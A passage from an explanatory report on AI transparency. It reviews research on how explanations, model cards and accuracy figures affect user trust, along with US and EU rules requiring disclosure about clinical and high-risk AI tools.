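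People can also distrust a good system because its explanations look wrong. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019) that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, also varied the quality of the model. In their study, 286 people judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's help. Some saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced each of the classifier's decisions, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights. The table shows average scores on a trust questionnaire.

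| Classifier's accuracy | No highlighting | Faithful highlighting | Random highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Highlighting never raised trust, and highlighting random words lowered it for the classifier with 76% accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that people will accept any explanation, although random words in a tweet are easier to recognise as nonsense than a fluent sentence with no content. The researchers also conclude that faithful explanations can't trick people into trusting a bad classifier. But nobody would sell a tool like their bad classifier, which was wrong 97% of the time about tweets that participants had just judged for themselves.

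Participants' behaviour was more worrying than their ratings. The best classifier made about one mistake for each person. Among people who had the correct answer when the classifier was wrong, 36% switched to its answer when shown faithful highlighting, 17% when random words were highlighted and 6% when nothing was. These figures are rough because each group had about 30 people (36% is perhaps 11 people and 6% is two), and Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous. Still, a supplier who looked only at the questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting made people more cautious.

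Similarly, the lawyer may like the sentence about comparing "the wording of each document with your request" because that is how she would do the job herself. Her approval doesn't show that the model works that way. The sentence would sound just as convincing if the model had learned to mark anything from the legal department as relevant.

### Professionals who inspect models for a living

Data scientists ought to be harder to reassure than most people. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular programs that chart how much each fact about a person contributes to a model's prediction. The researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of the programs to examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000.

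The researchers planted faults of the kind that the 11 professionals in the study meet at work. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as careless staff might do when filling in missing ages, so the chart showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 questioned the jump. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

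On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the programs because anyone could use them for free and many people did. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The lawyer's help page cites a conference paper, and that citation could reassure in the same way, by suggesting that other people have already done the checking.

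Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half of them saw charts altered to show the least important facts as the most important, and vice versa. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the people with correct charts did. About two thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready, although hardly anyone could explain what the scores on the charts meant. People with more machine learning experience were less willing to put the model into use.

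The survey had no group without charts, so it can't show how many people would have approved the model without them. Some participants relied on the model's accuracy figures or on instinct. The evidence that the charts reassured people comes mainly from participants' comments, such as one that a "comprehensive chart display" made it easy to reach a judgement.

### What suppliers choose to publish

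A supplier can also mislead readers with a figure that is entirely true. Suppose that the review tool is right 90% of the time, and that the supplier tests it on ten sets of 100 documents each. The results will vary by chance. Any one set has about a 6% chance of giving a result of 95% or better, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.058)¹⁰ ≈ 45%

The supplier could then publish "95% accurate in our tests" without inventing anything. It could also choose among definitions. The same sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.85 under one definition and 0.94 under another. The lawyer doesn't know that the other nine tests exist, and nothing on the help page would prompt her to ask, so she is unlikely to assume the worst about what the supplier left out, though buyers could in principle do so.

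This need not be dishonest. A team that scores 88% on one test may sincerely decide that the documents were unsuitable, but never question a score of 95%. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that most biased advice from doctors is similarly unintentional. A doctor who takes money from a drug company usually believes that the drug is good for her patients.

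The most detailed research on how disclosure affects the person who discloses also concerns conflicts of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosure. In experiments reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of something, such as a jar of coins, with help from an adviser who had more information. The adviser earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this could give more biased advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

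Cain and Banker give two explanations. Advisers may feel less obliged to hold back once they have warned the person they are advising, which psychologists call moral licensing. They may also exaggerate because they expect that person to discount what they say. Later experiments found that some people feel pressure to follow advice they distrust, because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eases when they can decide in private.

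An AI supplier might behave like these advisers, though this is speculation because the experiments involved individuals giving personal advice, not companies publishing documents. A supplier that has published a warning about handwritten notes might feel less urgency about fixing the problem. If it expects buyers to subtract ten points from any advertised figure, it has more reason to look for a test that gives 95%. The cases also differ because the advisers disclosed a motive, which doesn't show anyone how far to adjust a guess, whereas the lawyer can at least use a stated limitation to decide which documents to reread.

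### Whether reassurance does harm

If a tool is good, reassuring its users may be harmless or even useful. In the earlier example of 200 marks, the lawyer was right in 86.5% of her decisions, while a colleague who accepted everything was right in 95%. A text that contained no information but persuaded her to stop second-guessing the tool would have improved her results. Participants in a study by Erlei and colleagues likewise lost money by delegating too little, even when they could identify the one good system.

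This is a fair answer to the worry about empty explanations and impressive numbers, provided that someone has checked the tool and that missed errors do little harm. It doesn't help a buyer, because the supplier of a bad tool can publish the same text. It also leaves out the errors that good tools make, since the classifier that led people to give up correct answers was right 97% of the time.

Another defence of disclosures is that they help auditors and competitors even if ordinary users misread them. An auditor can recognise an empty disclosure or ask for the results that a supplier left out. Texas investigators questioned Pieces' hallucination rate only because the company had advertised one. A rival that loses customers to an inflated figure also has a motive to test it. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that competition for clients may make compulsory disclosure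 of conflicts of interest unnecessary, and that such disclosure can make advice worse.

But expertise offers less protection against the other kinds of reassurance. Doctors preferred models whose heat maps agreed with them, students of AI were impressed by numbers they couldn't interpret, and data scientists approved a model based on scrambled charts. An auditor who only reads the documentation could make all these mistakes. To avoid them, she has to run the model on cases where she knows the right answer.

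The most direct answer to selective disclosure is to require suppliers to publish all their results and to have someone check them. In the example above, the lawyer would then see all ten tests, which average about 90%. Experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that checking can also restrain the person who discloses. According to Cain and Banker, disclosure reduced bias in one study when clients got feedback and advisers had a reputation to protect, and in another when clients could punish bad advice.

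Cain and Banker doubt that these results apply to medicine. In both studies, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so an answer outside it was clearly a lie. But patients can rarely tell whether a treatment failed because the doctor was biased or because they were unlucky.

How easily a claim about an AI tool can be checked depends on how precise it is. If a supplier claims 95% accuracy on a named set of documents, anyone with the tool and the documents can repeat the test and find out whether the claim is false. A warning that the tool "may do less well on handwritten notes" fits almost any result, so no check could prove it false. A supplier that expects checks therefore has a reason to stay vague, unless the rules also require precision.

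Even a precise figure that an auditor has confirmed could raise users' trust without teaching them anything. A supplier could test whether users learn from its help page by giving some the real page and others a version with no content, then asking both groups to predict which of 20 documents the tool will get wrong. If the first group did no better, the page would have taught them nothing useful about where the tool fails, however much they trusted the tool.

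## Who reads the documentation of professional tools, and what it changes

In most experiments so far, researchers showed people the disclosure and often told them to read it. Nobody does this for a lawyer using an AI tool at work. The tool's help page can improve her work only if the supplier wrote something useful on it and she opens it, understands it, and changes what she does. Researchers know far more about what suppliers write than about what readers do after reading it.

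### What developers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* covered all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (about 43%) had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
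| Evaluation (test results) | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The first four rows roughly match the four parts of the lawyer's help page. Even among the most popular models, fewer than half the cards had a section on test results or limitations, while two thirds had a reference.

Developers seem to fill in model cards with whatever information they already have. They know how they trained the model, and software can write some of the rest. About 85% of the environmental sections came from templates in programs that build models automatically. Limitations take more thought, and Hugging Face's user research found that section was one of the two hardest to write. The share of cards with a limitations section also fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week, after adjusting for the type of model.

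Sections that are filled in can also contain little information. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production", but only about half described a weakness of the model or its data. Evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card to show results by group.

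Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so these cards may be worse than the documents that come with a commercial product. They also date from 2022.

### Forty-two better cards

The same researchers tested whether a fuller card leads more people to download a model. They picked 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote new cards of about 600 words, which took 40 minutes each on average. The team posted the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

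| | Models | Change in weekly downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

Downloads of the control models rose by 2.4% during the first comparison and did not change significantly during the second. The new cards therefore had no detectable effect in the first batch and apparently a large one in the second. The researchers call the overall result a moderate increase and suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden the effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both batches, and downloads of the control models were measured over the same holiday.

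Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. The second confidence interval is five times as wide as the first, much wider than the smaller number of models would explain. Downloads in that batch must have changed very unevenly from model to model, so a few models that were becoming popular anyway could account for much of the 29%.

Even a reliable increase in downloads would be weak evidence that anyone understood the models better. Nobody recorded whether the people who downloaded a model had opened its card, and a single program that fetches a model every time it starts can add many downloads. A longer card may also attract people simply because it makes the model look well maintained, which would reassure them without helping them understand it.

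More importantly, a good card should sometimes reduce downloads. Suppose a hospital's developer looking for a model to summarise medical notes learns from the card that its makers tested the model only on news articles. She ought to look elsewhere, but in this experiment her decision would have counted against the card. To measure understanding, the researchers would have had to ask people what the model does badly, or check whether they used it for tasks it suits.

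### What professionals ask for

Some designers have tried to adapt the model card to a particular profession. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a one-page label that gives front-line clinicians the information they need to decide when to use a model's output and when not to.

In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) asked eight clinicians in the Netherlands, and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI, to comment on this label and two alternatives. The alternatives were an ordinary model card and a document that followed TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for research papers about prediction models. All three described the same prediction model.

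Participants liked the model card least and the first page of the Model Facts label most. They also liked TRIPOD-AI because it resembled a research paper and covered which patients the developers had included, though some said they might as well read the paper itself. This ranking shouldn't carry much weight because everyone saw the documents in the same order and the researchers had deliberately formatted them differently, using bullet points in one, a table in another and continuous text in the third.

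Most participants said they wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. A clinician who knows that the developers left out pregnant women can set the tool aside when her patient is pregnant. Mingels cites a case in which this kind of information would have mattered. Developers built a breast cancer tool to estimate the risk of the cancer coming back in patients who had finished treatment, but others used it to guide the choice of initial treatment.

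Clinicians also wanted sensitivity and specificity, because they found it hard to act on an AUROC alone. They wanted to know when a result was good enough to base a treatment on. One wanted the number of patients in the training data as a sign of how reliable the model was. That number can mislead, since Epic's first sepsis model was trained on plenty of data and still performed poorly in Michigan.

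The AI experts complained that developers often fill in the limitations section too vaguely. One explained that a developer without much clinical background can't easily judge which limits are critical. This may partly explain why so many of these sections on Hugging Face are empty.

Clinicians might not read or understand the document they asked for. They said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read up on a model, and they expected people to ignore or forget disclaimers. One said of references that "people aren't going to look at them very much either". Those who took part were probably unusually interested, since 18 of the 26 clinicians Mingels invited did not take part, eight of them for lack of time. She also cites a 2025 study by Frey and others in which healthcare staff did not understand the performance table on a Model Facts label.

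Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025), in *From keywords to semantics*, held focus groups with 27 people who work with research data, including doctoral students, academics and local government analysts. The participants discussed how they would use a language model to find datasets. One of their most common requests was a direct link to each dataset and its description, so that they could check that the dataset existed. They also wanted a clear statement of the tool's limits, its version number and release date, and the name of whoever was responsible for it. They needed some of this information for their own readers, since researchers have to report how they searched.

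Participants said they would not let such a tool replace keyword search without this transparency. Yet almost all of them used Google to look for data, and Halstead and colleagues remark that participants recommended it "unashamedly" although it has similar biases. No language model built specifically for finding datasets existed when the participants met, so they were describing what they would want from a hypothetical one. Their use of Google suggests that they might accept a convenient tool with much less information than they asked for.

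### What designers did with a document

Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023), in *Designerly Understanding*, came closer to observing how people use documentation. They asked 23 designers, researchers and product managers who work on software to design a feature for a realistic scenario, in which users of a social network were sharing articles they hadn't understood. The feature had to use an existing model that picks out an article's main sentences. Participants received documentation adapted from Microsoft's, along with the model's output for 20 articles.

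The researchers identified four purposes for which participants wanted to understand the model.

| Purpose | Information they used or asked for |
|---|---|
| Think of ideas and discard risky ones | Intended uses, examples of output, possible harms |
| Treat some cases differently | Which kinds of article cause problems, results for each kind, the model's confidence |
| Inform the people who will use the feature | Limitations, performance, the model's confidence |
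| Argue for users within their own team | Possible harms, whether engineers could improve the model |

The documents influenced some designs. One participant limited the summaries to longer articles, and another ruled out opinion pieces. Several objected to using the model at all after reading a list of possible harms. But the interviewer had handed them that list and asked them to reconsider their designs, which may never happen at work. About half of the participants had read some form of model documentation in their jobs.

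Only five of the 23 said they understood the model well, and three of those five were among the six people with little experience of designing for AI. Yet five of those six did not look through several examples of the model's output, compared with two of the other 17. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not test anyone's understanding. Still, a supplier that asks its customers whether they need more information may not hear from those who need it most, because people who have seen little of a model's output may feel they already understand it.

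### Whether clinicians open the documentation

Medical software is a good place to look for evidence of whether users read documentation, because documentation exists and hospitals keep detailed records of what staff open. Epic provides briefs for its prediction models, which *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* compares to the leaflet in a package of medicine. US rules also require suppliers of certified health records software to disclose 31 kinds of information about predictive AI tools, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), although the federal health department has proposed dropping the requirement.

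The department argues, among other things, that hardly anyone reads the information. It says that most clinical users lack the time or technical background, and that there is no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator has opened any of it. The California Department of Justice (2026) quotes the department's proposal in a letter opposing it.

California replies that hospitals and other providers have told its investigators they want better information from suppliers. It also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In a 2025 survey with more than 150 responses from the group's members, about 90% rated transparency as important. The group has introduced model cards in 36 health systems.

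This doesn't refute the department's point, because people can call transparency important and never open a card, and a hospital can install cards that nobody reads. But the department's argument is weak too. The lack of public evidence may only mean that nobody has looked, since nobody seems to have published a count of how often clinicians open documentation about AI tools.

Researchers could probably track fairly cheaply who reads a tool's documentation. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (Amroze, Field and colleagues, 2019) examined whether access logs could show when primary care physicians opened alerts in their electronic inboxes and how they responded. A hospital might use similar records to see how many clinicians open a model's description, how long they keep it open, and whether they read it before first using the tool or only after a surprising alert.

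The hospital would also have to compare clinicians' decisions to find out whether the description changed anything. If the description warns that the model is unreliable for a certain group of patients, clinicians who have read it should overrule the model more often for that group than those who haven't, but not for other groups. The hospital would need to randomly choose which clinicians to remind to read it, since those who open such pages on their own are probably more careful anyway.

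Documentation can be useful even when few people read it. If one member of a purchasing committee reads it and rejects a bad tool, thousands of patients can benefit, though no nurse or doctor has opened it.

### Letting readers try the model

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) first showed 10 experts a standard model card for a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. All 10 doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand the card or know what to do with it. The researchers then tested this with 20 analysts from fields such as finance, insurance and education.

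After exploring the model's card, almost half of the analysts could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought that it sorted texts but couldn't say into which categories, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who explained it correctly weren't confident in their answer. Understanding the model was harder because the information was partly spread over two cards, one for the original model and one for the version adapted to this task. But developers often build on an existing model, as the supplier of the lawyer's review tool did.

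The researchers' interactive card began by stating the model's task plainly. Readers could type in their own sentences, say whether they agreed with the result, and see how accurate the model was on particular groups of sentences, such as those mentioning race or gender. The card showed a warning when a group had too few sentences to judge the model's accuracy.

Of the 20 analysts, 18 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use something like it in their daily work. However, everyone saw the standard card first and the new one second, after a demonstration. The study had no control group and did not quiz the analysts on where the model would fail. Much of the improvement came from clearer language and layout, which a supplier could copy without making the card interactive.

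Cheng and colleagues' admissions experiment provides better evidence for interaction, because people who could change an applicant's details did better on a quiz. A few trials can still mislead. Suppose the lawyer tries ten emails on her review tool. If it is right 80% of the time, the chance that it gets all ten right is:

> 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

A tool that is 95% accurate has a 60% chance of getting ten notes in a row right, so a perfect result tells a user less than she may think. She would learn more from testing ten handwritten notes, but she would only think to do that if she already knew that handwriting was a problem for the tool.

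Few analysts found the card useful for thinking about ethical risks or misuse. One asked how they were supposed to know what counted as an unintended use. Two worried that more guidance on ethics and safety could give people a false sense of security.

### Writing for particular readers

A supplier could instead ask readers what they need before writing anything. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022), in *A Field Study of a Human-Centered Process for Increasing AI Transparency*, followed teams at IBM that did this for four healthcare models over three months. The teams interviewed the intended readers, listed the questions to answer, wrote a FactSheet and revised it using the readers' comments. One developer skipped the first interviews to save time, and his team then had to rewrite much of the document.

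The researchers interviewed ten readers of the two finished FactSheets. The readers rated them highly for completeness, clarity and organisation, and nine preferred the FactSheet to earlier documentation. The tenth already knew the existing documents well and saw no advantage.

When the researchers asked what was missing, the answers depended on the reader's job:

- A product manager wanted prices, existing customers and a comparison with competing products.
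- Someone in a regulatory role wanted known risks and what the team had done about them.
- A researcher wanted to know where the data came from and how the team had cleaned it.
- A business analyst wanted to know which scores were good. "What's a good range?", he asked. "What's a bad range?"

The analyst asked the same question that Mingels' clinicians asked about treatment decisions. The developers can't answer it alone, because whether a score is good depends on the consequences of an error. A tool that misses 20% of relevant documents might be fine for a first look at a case but unacceptable for the final search.

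Writing this way takes a lot of time. Two people spent 39 hours between them on the first FactSheet, and three people spent 33 hours on the second, while the employee who wrote cards for Hugging Face needed 40 minutes for each. The documentation should save some of that time later. Readers said they would need fewer meetings to learn about a model, and a consultant was pleased that she could copy an approved description into a client document.

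Piorkowski and colleagues studied only readers inside the company, deliberately leaving out regulators, patients and other outsiders. They asked these readers whether the FactSheets were easy to understand, but did not test whether they had understood them. The study therefore shows that employees find such a document convenient, but not that it would help a doctor or a fraud investigator use the model better.

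### The buyer and the daily user

In the lawyer's firm, the head of litigation support chooses the review tool and the lawyer works with it. They need different things from a disclosure, because the head of litigation support has to decide once whether the tool is good enough for the firm's cases and better than its rivals, while the lawyer has to decide hundreds of times a day whether a particular mark is right.

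Most of what a model card contains, such as overall accuracy, a description of the test data and a version history, can help a buyer compare tools. She can also spend an afternoon on the document, ask the supplier questions and refuse to sign until she gets answers. The 20 analysts whom Crisan and colleagues interviewed described this kind of use. One would keep six or seven cards open to rule out unsuitable models, and another said that a good card would be a "godsend" for getting approval to bring in a machine learning tool. Eighteen said without prompting that they would share the interactive card with other people.

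Documentation could also give hospitals information they lack. Hospitals told the California investigators that they relied on their suppliers' assurances that a tool was fair, and that suppliers often withheld important details as trade secrets.

But there is little evidence that documentation helps buyers choose better. In Erlei and colleagues' simulated market, accuracy labels led people to better systems, but participants saw only one number for each system. Nobody has run a similar experiment with real model cards. Buyers can also misread model cards, as almost half of Crisan's analysts did. Technical training doesn't fully protect them, since most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' interviews overlooked planted faults.

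A long document is much less likely to help people who use a tool daily. One analyst in Crisan's study expected to lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds, and clinicians in Mingels' study doubted that busy colleagues would read one at all. Daily users can still benefit from the few facts that apply to the case in front of them. The best evidence for this is the experiment by Cabrera and others, in which descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors.

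She doesn't have to find those facts herself. The head of litigation support could read the full document and send her lawyers two sentences about handwritten notes. The supplier's designers could also have the software put handwritten notes in a separate folder for people to read, much as one of Liao and colleagues' participants limited summaries to longer articles. The lawyer would then benefit from the stated limitation without opening the help page.

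Some of the clinicians Mingels interviewed objected to software that would refuse to make a prediction for patients outside the model's intended population. One pointed out that some patients of 72 are in better condition than others in their sixties, and thought that a clinician should decide whether the model applies. To decide well, the clinician needs to know why the developers set the limit, so anyone who can overrule the software still needs access to the documentation that explains it.

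## Laws that require disclosure

The supplier of the lawyer's review tool probably has no legal duty to publish its help page. If the page makes false claims, a state attorney general can act under consumer-protection law, as Texas did against Pieces. But that law mostly applies to what suppliers choose to say, and this supplier could leave out the sentence about handwritten notes.

Lawmakers have gone further in medicine and in the European Union, where they require some suppliers to disclose specific facts. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these rules improved readers' understanding or decisions.

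### The US rule for health records software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, certifies electronic records software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. According to the California Department of Justice, nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three quarters of office-based doctors use certified software.

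In January 2024, ONC published a rule known as HTI-1, which covers tools that learn from training data to predict, classify or recommend. Developers do not have to include such tools in their software, as Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains. But from January 2025, a developer that supplied one, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, called source attributes. These are the main ones:

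| Subject | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who developed the tool and who paid for it |
| Purpose | What the tool produces, for which patients and users, and what part it should play in a decision |
| Limits | Uses the developer advises against, known risks and known limitations |
| Training data | Which patients the data included, how representative they were, and whether the tool uses facts such as race, sex or age |
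| Fairness | What the developer did to reduce bias |
| Outside testing | Who tested the tool on other data, where and how |
| Performance | Test results for validity and fairness, and references to any studies of the tool's effects |
| Maintenance | How the developer monitors and updates the tool, and how often |

The list covers three of the four components of the lawyer's help page, but not the description of how the model works. Developers may state that some items, including the results of outside tests, are not available. A hospital would then at least learn that no independent party had tested the tool.

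The HTI-1 rule requires the information to be in plain language, but users may have to click to find it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the permitted forms as "direct display, drill down, or link out", so a developer can comply by providing a link, even if most clinicians never notice it.

ONC expected users to judge for themselves whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. It also expected hospitals to choose more accurate tools as a result, and estimated that better sepsis models alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years.

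### Why ONC is removing the requirement

On 29 December 2025, when the requirement was less than a year old, ONC proposed dropping the source attributes as part of a wider deregulation called HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a fact sheet on the proposal, lists 34 of the 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision, including the one that contained the source attributes.

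ONC cited a presidential order on removing barriers to AI development and gave four further reasons:

- Clinicians seem not to read source attributes, because most lack the time or technical background.
- The expected benefits have not appeared. ONC knew of no research showing that hospitals evaluated or used AI better, and no public evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.
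- Other technology companies sell similar tools without having to meet the same requirements.
- The requirements are burdensome and hold back innovation.

ONC's evidence is thin. It based the claim about clinicians' time and background on an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to supply the information. Those companies had been supplying it for only about three and a half months. Researchers had also had little time, so the lack of research is not surprising. For comparison, Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model appeared three years after the model did.

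California's attorney general responded to each of ONC's arguments in February 2026. He argued that a presidential order does not free an agency from having to justify its decision, and that ONC should improve model cards if clinicians find them hard to use. He described dropping a requirement because some competitors escape it as a "lowest common denominator" approach. He also expected reliable information to speed up the adoption of good tools.

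His evidence also has gaps. California's inquiry into hospitals began in August 2022, more than two years before developers had to supply source attributes. Hospitals complained that they knew too little about their tools, which shows that they needed information but not that the source attributes met that need.

The letter also describes a program that many American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. It treated high past spending as a sign of medical need. Black patients often had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the program underestimated how ill they were. Hospitals could have learned from a source attribute that the program predicted costs, but someone would still have had to realise why that was a problem. Researchers exposed the problem in 2019 by comparing patients' scores with their health.

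The attorney general's strongest point concerns Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. Its regulations require providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or similar characteristics. HTI-1 required developers to supply that information. Without that requirement, hospitals still have the duty but have to get the information some other way.

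ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. Most of it takes effect on 28 December, 60 days after publication, according to the rule's text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026). *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version removes 14 criteria and revises seven. ONC dropped 20 of its 34 planned removals but went ahead with removing the source attributes. Developers also no longer have to follow the risk-management practices for predictive tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

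A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some commenters said that the real readers of the information were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value, but replied that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the non-discrimination rule. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule in general terms but did not mention source attributes.

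ONC expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $108.1 million a year. It had earlier estimated that better sepsis models would bring benefits of up to $3 billion over ten years, or $300 million a year. If about 36% of that benefit had been real, it would have matched the savings from the whole rule (108.1 ÷ 300). The comparison is rough, because the two estimates use different methods and the $3 billion was an upper limit based on an untested assumption about what hospitals would do. Still, the benefit could have been as large as the savings, and nobody investigated whether it was real.

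### From "little used" to "not useful"

Insights, another part of the certification programme, makes developers report how people use their software. ONC could have added a count of how often users opened the source attributes. Instead, in April 2025 it cut the reports to a single measure, about apps that draw data from patient records.

Suppose a count had shown that no doctor or nurse ever opened them. The attributes could still be useful in several ways.

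Hospital staff who choose software may read the source attributes. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online handbook on managing AI in hospitals, makes them a required item on its checklist for new clinical tools. It also states that the rule led several academic medical centres to adopt model cards for tools they built themselves. This is weak evidence of use, since a checklist doesn't show that anyone rejected a tool. But a count of what clinicians open during care would miss this use.

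The duty to disclose can also change what developers do. If a company would have to admit that nobody outside it had tested its tool, it has a reason to arrange a test, as long as it believes some customer might read the disclosure.

Low use may also be due to the format. Clinicians in Mingels' study wanted to compare a patient with those in the training data, which is slow to do with a list of 31 items behind a link. It would be quicker to show a sentence on the screen when a patient falls outside the tested group.

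None of this shows that the source attributes helped. It is fair to expect evidence that a costly requirement is beneficial, and HTI-1's supporters had assumed, without testing it, that information would improve hospitals' choices. Many organisations also kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis model for months after the requirement began. Frequent use of the source attributes would not have proved a benefit either, since a page can reassure clinicians without informing them.

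ONC could have tested the requirement by having a randomly chosen half of developers start a year early. Researchers could then have compared how often hospitals replaced or adjusted the two groups' tools.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, while a small rural hospital may have to accept what it is given.

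The same post describes records from a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). A description written before the pilot could not have included that figure. It is public because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued to get them.

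### The FDA's test of independent review

ONC left the safety of algorithms partly to the FDA, which regulates medical devices. But the FDA does not regulate all clinical software, and one condition for avoiding regulation is a kind of disclosure.

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
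- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

Congress apparently expected clinicians who can see the reasons for advice to catch bad advice themselves, which would make a government review unnecessary.

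The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that suppliers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. Suppliers should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data the developers used and how they validated the algorithm. With each recommendation it makes, the software should show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and any important gaps in the data. The FDA therefore recommends both a transparency disclosure and an output explanation. It does not accept independent review as a safeguard for urgent decisions, because a clinician would not have time for it.

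The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. It could not change the four conditions, which are set by statute, but it relaxed how it applies them. Previously, software generally had to offer a range of options, and a program that named a single treatment counted as a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

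Independent review matters more after this change. A doctor who sees three possible treatments has to think about which to choose, but if she sees only one, she can accept it without examining the reasons for it.

In HTI-5, ONC is removing a disclosure because it says most clinicians lack the time or background to use it. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the policy of another part of the health department, which leaves software unregulated only if clinicians can review a similar disclosure.

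The FDA has a partial answer. If software recommends a lower dose because the patient has poor kidney function, and shows the blood test and the guideline, a doctor can confirm the reason in seconds. She can't check a recommendation that quickly when the model combines hundreds of facts about the patient. The legal test also depends only on whether the software is meant to allow a review, not on whether clinicians carry one out.

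No published study seems to have measured how often they do. The closest evidence comes from a study by Chanda and colleagues, in which physicians had to judge the sources behind each answer. The physicians still often switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that seemed to have support.

### Article 13 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and many medical devices. Under Article 13, the provider of such a system must supply instructions for use to its deployers, meaning the organisations or people who use it in their work. The instructions must cover, among other things:

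- the system's intended purpose
- its level of accuracy, the metrics behind that figure, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from predictable misuse
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people and information about the training data
- how people should oversee the system and interpret its output

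The instructions can be digital and must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" as well as comprehensible to deployers. A recital, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, recommends that the instructions include examples of the system's limitations and of uses to avoid. Lawmakers expected deployers to interpret the output correctly and use the system appropriately.

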